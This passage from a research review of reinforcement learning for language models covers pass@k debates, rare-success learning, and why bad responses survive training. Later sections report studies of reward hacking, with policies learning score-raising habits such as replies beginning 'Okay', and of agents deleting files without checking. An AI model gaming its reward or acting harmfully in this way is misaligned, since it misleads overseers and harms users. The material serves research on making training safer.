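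The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With too few examples, the results could get worse. One Qwen model started close to the human level, and its ratio on an American survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. On the programming problems, fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it.

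A theorem in the paper explains why enough data should help. The model's chance of a match can differ from people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If fine-tuning reduces that divergence to 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. The theorem guarantees the right amount of variety only if the examples represent the target population. Examples from two teacher models do not represent the full range of good answers, so these results support the view that Think's loss of variety came from narrow examples rather than from imitation itself.

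### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In ordinary training, the reference model is also the starting policy, so the target favours the answer that already has the head start. The sampling and objective explanations therefore usually predict the same winner. To separate them in the task with 1 and 2, researchers could fine-tune the model to answer 2 most of the time, then start reinforcement learning from that version while keeping the original as the reference. Both answers would still earn a reward of 1. The runs should move back towards 1 if the target determines the outcome, or end on 2 if the head start does.

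In the three-response example, suppose the policy starts with A at 0.1 and B at 0.6, and the reference model has these probabilities reversed. At β = 0.1, the target still favours A by 6 to 1, but under the plain policy gradient B's logit at first rises at a rate of 0.126 and A's at 0.057, so B's lead grows. Under the natural gradient, which removes the effect of response probability on the update, the rates are 0.21 for B and 0.57 for A, so A gains on B from the start. Running both optimisers with several seeds would show how much of the collapse comes from the extra reinforcement of common answers and how much from chance.

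Training two models, one with the original reward and one with the preference for familiar text subtracted from it, would test whether typicality explains the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues did not run this comparison. Short jokes would suit it, because many of them are equally good. If both models lose the same amount of variety, typicality is not the cause.

Researchers could test the supervised stage by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on the same prompts and the same number of examples, using examples from two teachers for one copy and from twenty for the other. Both copies would then go through identical reinforcement learning. This would show whether a broader set of examples has a lasting benefit or later training removes it, as DPO removed much of the variety that Instruct had regained.

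## Whether training can raise good responses the model rarely gives

In the three-response example, B starts with a probability of 0.1, so training samples it fairly often. Many good responses start with a far lower probability. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, reinforcement learning might make that solution common, or it might never reward it because the model never happens to give it during training. Some researchers think current training only sharpens a model, making it more reliable on problems it could already solve within a few hundred attempts. Others think training can lead a model to solutions it would not otherwise have found.

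### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, using pass@k. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. If training had taught new solutions, they reasoned, the trained models should have stayed ahead even when both had many attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The curves were similar for code and visual reasoning. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

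A base model might guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, raised the share of problems solved within k attempts for every k. The researchers concluded that distillation can expand the set of problems a model can solve, but current reinforcement learning does not. They left open whether much longer training or better exploration would change this.

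### What a pass@k curve can show

A softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model sampled at temperature 1 could in principle write any response. Given enough attempts, it would solve every problem, but so would a program that picked tokens at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. Since the base model could already write any response, no training method can add a new one, whether it is distillation or reinforcement learning. The two methods can therefore differ only in how often good responses appear.

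Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 256, this is 92% if p is 0.01 and 2.5% if p is 0.0001. If training lowers p from 0.01 to 0.0001, the problem will usually seem to have become unsolvable when tested with 256 attempts. But the trained model would succeed 34% of the time with 4,096 attempts, and almost always with 100,000. So when a base model overtakes its trained version at large k, this shows that training made some solutions much rarer, but doesn't show that they have disappeared.

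Yue and colleagues sampled with top-p 0.95, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, about 5% of the probability in total. A response that needs one of those tokens has no chance of appearing because the sampler removes the token, even though the model gives it some probability.

They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model, to test whether those solutions were already typical of the base model. On two AIME problems, they were about as predictable under the base model as the likelier of its own responses. This is weak evidence, because perplexity averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model takes once in 10,000 times, that step raises the solution's perplexity by less than 1%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never produce it.

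### When crossovers are real

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the data support the crossing of the two curves, which many papers treat as an established fact. The estimates at neighbouring values of k come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that the curves cross. Yang instead compared the two models problem by problem and computed a confidence band for the whole curve of differences. Yang counted a crossover only if the band lay entirely above zero at some smaller k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

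Only one of nine public models met this standard at ordinary limits on response length. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for testing many models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. All four appeared to fall behind their base models between k = 25 and k = 74, but the evidence was too weak to establish this for three of them.

Response length matters because a response that reaches the token limit usually counts as wrong, and base models tend to reach it more often. The table shows this for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the same 1,000 problems.

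| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Established |

The short limit put the base model at a disadvantage, which hid a real crossover. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens instead cut off the trained models more often, so they scored below the base model at every k.

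Yang then ran a cleaner test, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR led its base model by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 2.0 at k = 128. ProRL, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. Both crossovers met the standard. Of two 7-billion-parameter models, one stayed ahead of its base model throughout and the other drew level, so crossovers are not a general result of reinforcement learning.

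### Equal starting rates can end far apart

Two problems that a model solves equally often before training can have very different success rates afterward. In Yang's data, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, because splitting the trained model's attempts into halves gave 53 and 52 successes out of 64 for the first problem and none in either half for the second. These results contradict the simplest account of sharpening, in which a fixed rule turns a problem's old success rate into a new one, raising high rates and lowering low ones.

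The base model's success rate does not show whether its wrong answers are scattered or concentrated. If most of them repeat the same mistake, training may strengthen that mistake along with, or instead of, the rare correct answer.

The spread matters at large k because gains and losses don't cancel. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.1 to 0.8 adds almost nothing to its pass@128, which was already near 100%, but lowering another problem's rate from 0.1 to zero also reduces its pass@128 to zero. Yang found that hard problems improved on average, and that the loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved.

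Yang reports that removing these problems eliminates every crossover. This is limited evidence, because a trained model can't trail at the largest k once every problem that it alone failed is removed. Further sampling is better evidence. In an earlier test of ProRL, 13 of 22 such problems still had no correct answer after 4,352 attempts each.

The same figures imply that DeepScaleR also solved about 12 problems that its base model had not. It failed on 33 that the base model had solved in 128 attempts, and the curve shows only the net difference, a deficit of 2.0 points.

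### A puzzle world with a known starting point

In an ordinary language model, researchers can only estimate how rare a good response was before training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a small world in which they could set how rare it was. They trained small language models from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the player has a key and a hammer. The key opens a normal chest 80% of the time, and the hammer never does. Only the hammer opens a changed chest. Every failure produces the same message, so a player whose key has failed can't tell whether the chest was changed or the key failed by chance.

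If 5% of chests are changed, the probability that a chest is changed rises, by Bayes' rule, to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer is the better choice when this probability is above 44%, so the best player switches to it after two failures. The training games came from a scripted player that switched with the Bayesian probabilities, and the models learned to do nearly the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO then changed these rates to 10% and 77%. Most of the rewards came from using the key, but training still made the models switch more often after two failures, when the hammer was the better choice.

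The researchers then made the switch rare by mixing in games from a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Depending on the mixture, the rate at which the hammer appeared after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. Each model faced nine rules of this kind, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. A run counted as learning a rule if the probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points.

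Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules, 19 learned some of them, and 53 learned all nine. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of the 90 runs learned more than half of the rules. Training instead lowered the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

### Counting successful groups

A GRPO group can reinforce the switch only if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. The pass@k formula gives the chance of this, with the group size N in place of k. Adding these chances over every group in a run gives the expected number of such groups, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated from the base model before training.

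The expected number of successful groups predicted which runs would improve sharply. About one run in ten did so when it was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. It also predicted that large groups would do worse when the total number of attempts was fixed. The table shows results for the most frequent switch, with ten runs in each row.

| Group size | Total attempts | Runs that took off |
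|---|---|---|
| 4 | 102,400 | 9 |
| 16 | 102,400 | 9 |
| 64 | 102,400 | 3 |
| 256 | 102,400 | 1 |
| 256, each problem shown eight times | 819,200 | 10 |

With groups of 256, the original budget covers only 400 problems. About 20 of these have a changed chest, so the expected number of successful groups is at most about 20, no matter how often the hammer wins within each group.

The researchers explain that a second success in a group adds little because the group already favours the hammer. GRPO's formula doesn't fully support this. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update from a fixed number of attempts is proportional to (N − 1)/N, so larger groups should do slightly better. The link between the number of successful groups and the success of training is therefore an observed pattern rather than a consequence of the algorithm. The pattern is fairly robust. Under all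 twelve changes the researchers made to the training recipe, the number of successful groups predicted success better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. But the threshold varied, with a lower learning rate requiring two to three times as many successful groups and a KL penalty about one and a half times as many.

The most important test used the switch that appeared in 1 in 232 decisions, which no run had learned. The researchers gave ten runs four times the original budget and another ten runs eight times. The count predicted that 15.1 of the 20 would learn the switch, and 15 did. This suggests that the earlier runs failed to learn this switch because they had too few attempts, not because of a limit of reinforcement learning. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that half of the runs would learn it with about 40 times the original budget.

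Success also depends on how a run distributes its attempts. Splitting a fixed budget among eight fresh starts lowered the success rate from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10, because each restart discarded earlier progress. Repeating problems helped more than the number of attempts alone predicted, because the model became more likely to succeed on a problem as it practised.

The figure of 35 comes from small models trained on one kind of decision in an artificial language, so it should not be applied to other models. The researchers tried to extend the work to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, but it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not run the training.

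### Why a skill can spread to cases the model never tried

In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The claim in the title *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* still holds if training reinforces a general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

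All the rules have the same structure, and the model probably handles them with shared parameters. If so, succeeding with the hammer on a chest also makes the right switch more likely for other obstacles. This would explain why runs learned every rule or none, although the researchers have not looked inside the models to confirm it.

In a real model, success on one problem can make a rare solution to another more likely, even if every attempt at the second problem has failed. The three-response example leaves out this effect because it gives each response its own logit.

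### Evidence from larger models

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, provides evidence of this kind for agents that search through documents. After three rounds of training on biomedical reports, the agent's average score on its first attempt matched the base model's best score from eight attempts, and its best score from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. Training improved the score at every number of attempts tested, whereas pure sharpening should help less as the number grows.

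Researchers trained a related agent on questions that require finding a single person, place or thing, after removing those the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained agent solved 37.2% of the removed questions at least once in 16 attempts, which the researchers regard as direct evidence of new capability. Some of the improvement could be luck. If the base model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 without any training. Sampling the base model again would show how much of the 37.2% this explains. Sixteen attempts is also a low limit, since the crossovers in mathematics often appear only with more attempts.

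*AuXSpec* (2026) extended the comparison to 256 attempts per problem, using a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, and the supervised model it started from solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it might close with many more attempts. Still, this is strong evidence that training can make a model commonly produce solutions that would otherwise take hundreds of attempts to find.

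Other recent tests find little or no expansion in the range of problems models can solve. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested models before and after training on 250 difficult mathematics problems, using the same prompt format, and found that pass@256 changed by at most 0.4 points. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) checked 121 problems that only the trained models seemed to solve, and counted only three as real gains in physics. The base model could solve many of the others with more samples, and some answers differed only in form.

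Choosing problems by their results also makes training seem to discover more than it did. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that one method solved at least once in 16 attempts while the base model and the ordinary trained model failed every time. The method's success rate on these problems fell from 9.4% in the original samples to 3.6% when the researchers took 256 samples, so they did not count the problems as beyond the ordinary trained model's reach.

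### Making the first successes easier to find

Training can find rare successes through more attempts or by rewarding partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the full quotation, one model's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, and another's rose from 0.5% to 10%. They describe the second run as a complete failure, although the success rate rose twentyfold. When they rewarded partial matches, the second model reached nearly 50%.

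They repeated the comparison on one AIME problem, which the base model solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, and also giving credit for five steps of the known solution raised it to 92.2%. The base model had already solved the problem in about 5 of 128 attempts, although they present the result as learning beyond the pass@k limit. The experiment shows that feedback on intermediate steps can make a rare solution common much faster. Giving this feedback required knowing the steps in advance. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate stayed at 0% even with credit for steps, although it learned some of them.

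A stronger model can also supply the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers per problem to find each model's current limit. They chose 20 problems near that limit, ten the model rarely solved and ten it had not solved at all. The model imitated a teacher's solutions to these before continuing with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain fits Yue and colleagues' view that imitation can introduce solutions, and shows that reinforcement learning may need only a few examples to build on.

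In Yang's controlled comparison, imitation also did better than GRPO at large k. Yang started from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained four versions with GRPO and one on reference solutions, then sampled up to 4,096 answers to hard problems from a set of 3,000. The GRPO versions fell behind the base model near k = 200 and ended 10 to 17 problems behind it, though these deficits were within the margin of error. The version trained on solutions ended 24 problems ahead of the base model, a difference too large to attribute to chance. All five versions were trained only briefly, so the result doesn't show what longer GRPO runs would do.

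### A dispute about budget

An evaluator may count a solution as new because the base model never produced it in a limited number of attempts, even though training sees enough successes to reinforce it. Suppose a useful step would succeed on average once in 10,000 attempts on any of 10,000 similar problems. An evaluator who samples one problem 256 times will probably conclude that the model can't solve it. A training run that makes eight attempts at every problem should see about eight successes in total, and if the step relies on shared parameters, all eight contribute to the same skill.

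Eight may still be too few. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on problems the base model almost never solves, even with larger batches or longer runs. This is compatible with the puzzle experiments if successes on these problems were too rare for extra attempts to matter, or if the problems had too little in common for solving one to help with another.

The disagreement is easier to test in this form. Before training, researchers could estimate how often a rare skill succeeds across all the training problems and calculate how many successful groups to expect. They could then increase the number of attempts and see whether runs begin to succeed at the predicted point, as they did in the puzzle world. If large language models kept failing well above that point, that would be good reason to think reinforcement learning has a limit that more attempts can't overcome.

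## Why some bad responses survive training

Rare bad responses are hard to remove because training seldom samples them, which also makes rare good responses hard to make more likely. Common bad responses can survive if nearly every sample contains the same mistake, leaving the algorithm with nothing better to compare them with. An action that usually works but occasionally causes serious harm can also survive because its average reward is higher than a safer action's.

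### Bad responses too rare to sample

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, a group of 64 responses has about a 0.6% chance of containing one, but a million uses would produce about 100. A test of 10,000 responses would contain no dangerous answers 37% of the time. *PosteriorBench* (2026) adds that users give models more varied inputs than testers do, which creates more chances for a failure that testing missed.

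When the dangerous answer is sampled, GRPO penalizes it heavily. As the only failure in a group of 64, it has an advantage of −√63, or about −7.9. But it is rarely sampled. Exact gradients would not help much, because the expected update to a response's logit is still its probability times its advantage. In a policy with one good response (reward 1) and one bad one (reward 0), each with its own logit, lowering the bad response's probability from 10% to 5% takes about 6 units of training time, while lowering it from 0.01% to 0.005% takes about 5,000. The natural policy gradient would need about 0.7 units in either case, but computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter in the model.

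*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves more generally that if two reward functions differ only on responses that are improbable at the start, training on either gives nearly the same policy. A developer could therefore reward the dangerous answer by mistake with almost no effect on the policy, if that answer is improbable at the start. The guarantee weakens as training continues, because the maximum starting probability it allows for these responses shrinks exponentially with training time.

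An average of 1 in 10,000 may also hide large differences between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Every query might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, or one query in 10,000 might produce the behaviour every time. In the second case, the behaviour never appears in training unless that query is included, and even then every response in its group is bad, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

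Developers can learn about a failure from a forecast, but they still need examples of it for training. Collecting 100 examples of a 1-in-10,000 behaviour takes about a million samples. *PosteriorBench* tested ways to produce realistic examples with less compute. System prompts and steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activations, stopped improving while their examples were still far from the model's natural ones. Further training could produce closer matches, but only with a prohibitive amount of compute, and no earlier training method beat collecting real examples by repeated sampling and fine-tuning on them. Estimating how often a failure occurs may be easier. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) provoked extreme resource use in twelve models and estimated its probability under a reference set of prompts.

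### Bad responses so common that the samples agree

If the bad response has a probability of 0.99 and the good one 0.01, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain both, and two random draws for a DPO pair include both only 2% of the time.

The average reward is 0.01 out of a possible 1, so there is plenty of room for improvement, but even the exact gradient is small. The expected push on the good response's logit is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps little because it has no effect on groups in which every response gets the same reward. With groups of eight, it narrows the difference from 25-fold to about 18-fold.

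Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general limit. For any prompt,

size of the expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3),

where L is the response length, γ is the most that the model's logits can respond to a small change in its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. The mean reward does not appear. A prompt that the model nearly always gets wrong can therefore teach it as little as one that it nearly always gets right. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of the whole batch, but this doesn't stop other prompts from dominating the update.

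The experiments in the 2023 paper used GPT-2 and T5-base, small models from before instruction tuning became standard. In three of seven text datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. One was NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages. The untuned model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its responses were about equally bad. Reinforcement learning changed the reward less on prompts with little initial variation than on others. Across the NarrativeQA prompts, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

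Poor sampling could have caused this pattern, so the researchers also used classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained models to spread their probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, cutting the standard deviation to a tenth multiplies reinforcement learning's minimum time by 100 but adds only a fixed amount to the time supervised fine-tuning needs.

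Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses did not solve the problem on NarrativeQA. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. Fine-tuning with labels for only 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual supervised steps still gave 96% of the reward.

Modern models usually go through supervised fine-tuning first, which removes many of these cases but not all. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that, in training with automatic checks, most prompts are already too easy or still too hard, and their rewards barely vary. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a simple policy-gradient step is at least proportional to the variance of the reward.

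### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A bad response can survive training even when the reward model ranks it below a good one, if their scores are nearly equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time.

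To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with six reward models, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the six, an altered copy of the true reward, ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were closer together, with a variance of 0.11. The other five ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own responses correctly, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Over the first pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses.

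Six reward models are a small sample for a correlation, and one of them was built to illustrate the point. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because a model trained on inaccurate scores can eventually do worse on the true reward. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel a uniform shrinking of the scores within a group, but it would magnify any noise in them by the same factor.

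A flawed response can also survive because it is common and better than most of the alternatives, which Shang and colleagues tested in a 2026 paper. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at first, it sometimes learned only that one under the half-point reward. Once nearly every response earns the same half point, the samples again differ too little in reward for learning to continue. In other cases, though, the model quickly learned both constraints with partial credit when the stricter reward failed.

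They also tried to predict which reward models would train a language model best. Ignoring ranking errors on responses that scored below average usually improved the prediction, but giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help. The correlations stayed below 0.4, so the theory about which reward errors matter is only a weak guide to choosing a reward model.

### Harm that the average hides

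An agent asked to free up disk space can delete files immediately or first check whether anyone needs them. Deleting immediately usually works, but it causes harm if someone needs the files, which the agent can't know without checking. The same action therefore earns different rewards in different episodes (attempts at the task).

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which acting directly has a 10% chance of losing 1.5 points of reward, an average loss of 0.15. Checking first always loses 0.3, so acting directly is better on average. A user who strongly dislikes rare disasters might still prefer to check. The paper represents this preference with entropic risk, a measure that gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. With a risk aversion of 2, acting directly is as bad as a certain loss of 0.53, so checking is better by 0.23.

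The researchers trained agents on three benchmarks in which every request was harmless but roughly a tenth of episodes contained a hidden hazard. Harmful episodes carried only 10%, 2% and 4% of the objective's weight on the three benchmarks. The untrained agents sometimes checked before acting, but this became less common during GRPO training. The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present on SafeTask, the paper's own benchmark.

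| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalties × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

GRPO was optimizing the reward as written. The researchers kept only tasks on which acting directly earned 0.03 to 0.30 more reward on average than the best safe approach, and for two of the three models, every request included an instruction to make as few tool calls as possible. The results show what happens when the reward penalizes rare harm too lightly, but not how often developers make that mistake.

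Agents still caused harm in about 95% of hazardous episodes after the penalty was made eight times larger, although that increase should have given checking a higher average reward than acting directly. With the median hazard rate of 8% and the median penalty of 0.70, it lowers the average reward for direct action by another 0.39 per episode, which is more than direct action's largest lead over checking. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and a worked example supports them. Suppose 2 of 32 episodes check first, and each of the other 30 has an 8% chance of causing harm. About 8% of such groups contain no harm, so rewards differ only by the small reduction for checking. However small that reduction is, the division turns it into an advantage of −3.87 for both checking episodes. In a group with three harmful episodes, even an unlimited penalty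 gives each checking episode an advantage of at most +0.32. Averaged over all groups, training still pushes slightly against checking. At a hazard rate of 12%, a large enough penalty would make training favour checking, so this explanation fits tasks with rarer hazards better than the others.

TAP, short for Tail-Aware Post-training, changes how GRPO calculates advantages. It standardizes the rewards in a group of G, gives each episode a weight proportional to exp(−2 × standardized reward), scales the weights to sum to 1, and sets

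advantage = 1 − G × weight.

In a group of 32 episodes with 27 direct successes (reward 1), two checked successes (0.7) and three harmful episodes (−0.5), GRPO gives advantages of +0.36, −0.32 and −3.07. TAP gives +0.99, +0.96 and −9.54, so it reinforces checking almost as much as direct success. Under TAP, direct action has a negative average advantage once the harmful episodes are included.

In most cases, agents trained with TAP completed about as many tasks as those trained with GRPO, so they did not become safer by refusing tasks. The TAP agents still caused harm in 57% to 82% of hazardous SafeTask episodes. The spread of rewards shrinks during training, and without the standardizing step, the extra weight on bad outcomes would shrink too. Gemma's harm rate without that step was 99.6%.

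TAP also depends on harm appearing in most groups. In a group without harm, the two checking episodes earn the lowest rewards, and TAP gives them an advantage of −14.9, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. A hazard with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in only 0.3% of groups of 32. On the other two benchmarks, the researchers made the hazard appear in 40% of training episodes and adjusted the weights to match its real rate of 10%. Developers can do this only for hazards they already know how to simulate.

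### Bad habits that shrink but persist

Even a penalty aimed at a specific habit may not eliminate it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and short stories. When the reward model was the only training signal, the policy learned habits that raised its score without improving quality. By the end of training, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

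The Dynalize method has a second language model read 32 sampled responses every five steps, look for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and write a penalty for them. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for each penalized habit it shows. On new conversations, counselling replies had fewer than two of these habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. The most common habits, such as asking several questions at once, became much rarer but persisted at low rates until the end of training. Some less common ones disappeared within a few steps.

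The policy gradient predicts this kind of slowdown. If a habit has its own logit and earns 0.5 less reward than the alternative, lowering its probability from 50% to 5% takes about 25 units of training time, and lowering it from 5% to 0.5% takes about 185 more. A habit can also survive wherever it raises the reward model's score by more than the 0.5 penalty. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

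The habits that disappeared from the samples may still occur at low rates. Dynalize drops a penalty if no response in a step's sample triggers it. With 512 responses per step, a habit that occurs in 0.1% of responses would be absent from the sample 60% of the time, so its penalty could end while the habit persisted. In the story-writing run, a penalty for excessive length had to be added at step 25 and again at step 45.

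### When generalisation reaches unsampled responses

The calculations use separate logits, so they leave out the effects of shared parameters. Those effects probably explain how a model in the puzzle experiments learned a switch it had never tried. Penalizing one bad response could likewise make similar ones less likely, including some that training never samples. The NarrativeQA result also supports this, since labels for 1% of prompts made later reinforcement learning far more effective on the full set.

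Shang and colleagues give a formula for this effect in a simplified model where each response has a list of features. The push on a response's logit is its own probability times its advantage, plus the same product for every other response, multiplied by how much that response's features overlap with its own. Suppose the three-response example also had a response D, a variant of mistake C with a probability of 0.0001. D contributes −0.00007 to its own logit. If its overlap with C is 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical features, C contributes −0.021, which is 300 times as much. But if D also has an overlap of 0.2 with the correct answer A, A contributes +0.036, and the net push on D's logit is upward.

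Penalties most plausibly generalise to an unsampled bad response when it shares its fault with responses that training often penalises, and when the model represents that fault differently from good behaviour. An insult in unusual words might meet both conditions. Generalisation is less plausible for a deletion command that is right on most systems and disastrous on one, because the command closely resembles many good responses. It is also doubtful when the failure occurs only with a kind of prompt that training doesn't include.

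The counselling experiments show that the effect of a penalty can be narrow. Under Dynalize, the policy was already being penalised for other kinds of padding, but replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered them. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the known habits, but a new policy still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways. Generalisation can also spread bad habits. In story writing without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

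Developers can test for generalisation by leaving one known kind of failure out of training and measuring its rate before and after. If the failure initially occurs in 1 in 10,000 samples and its rate halves, a million samples would contain about 100 cases before training and about 50 afterwards.

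## Whether pushing down bad responses helps or harms

A model's probabilities sum to 1, so making one response less likely makes others more likely. This helps only if good responses become more likely. Experiments have had mixed results. In some DPO runs, pushing down rejected responses also made the preferred ones less likely and left a model less safe. On mathematics problems, however, a model trained only by penalizing its wrong answers became more accurate and still gave varied answers.

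### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose each response has its own logit and an update penalises only the mistake, C, by lowering its log probability. The softmax gradient lowers C's logit in proportion to 1 minus C's probability, here 0.7. It raises the other logits in proportion to those responses' own probabilities, 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. If the logits change by exactly these amounts, C's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.11 and A's rises from 0.60 to 0.81, but B's falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The ratio of A to B therefore grows from 6 to almost 10.

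Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple softmax classifier, penalising one output always raises the probability of the most likely other output, and they observe that unlikely outputs tend to become even less likely. The effect is worse if the penalised output was already rare. The table shows the same kind of step with C starting at 0.30 and at 0.01, and with A and B starting at a ratio of 6 to 1 in both cases.

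| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C common, before | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| C common, after | 0.808 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| C rare, before | 0.849 | 0.141 | 0.010 |
| C rare, after | 0.922 | 0.076 | 0.002 |

When C is rare, the step removes less than 0.01 from C and nearly halves B.

On-policy sampling limits this damage because it seldom samples C once C is rare. Cutting C's probability from 0.30 to 0.01 makes each small penalty about ten times as harmful to B, but training applies the penalty only a thirtieth as often, so the expected harm falls to about a third. Training on a fixed dataset penalizes C equally often, however rarely the model now produces it.

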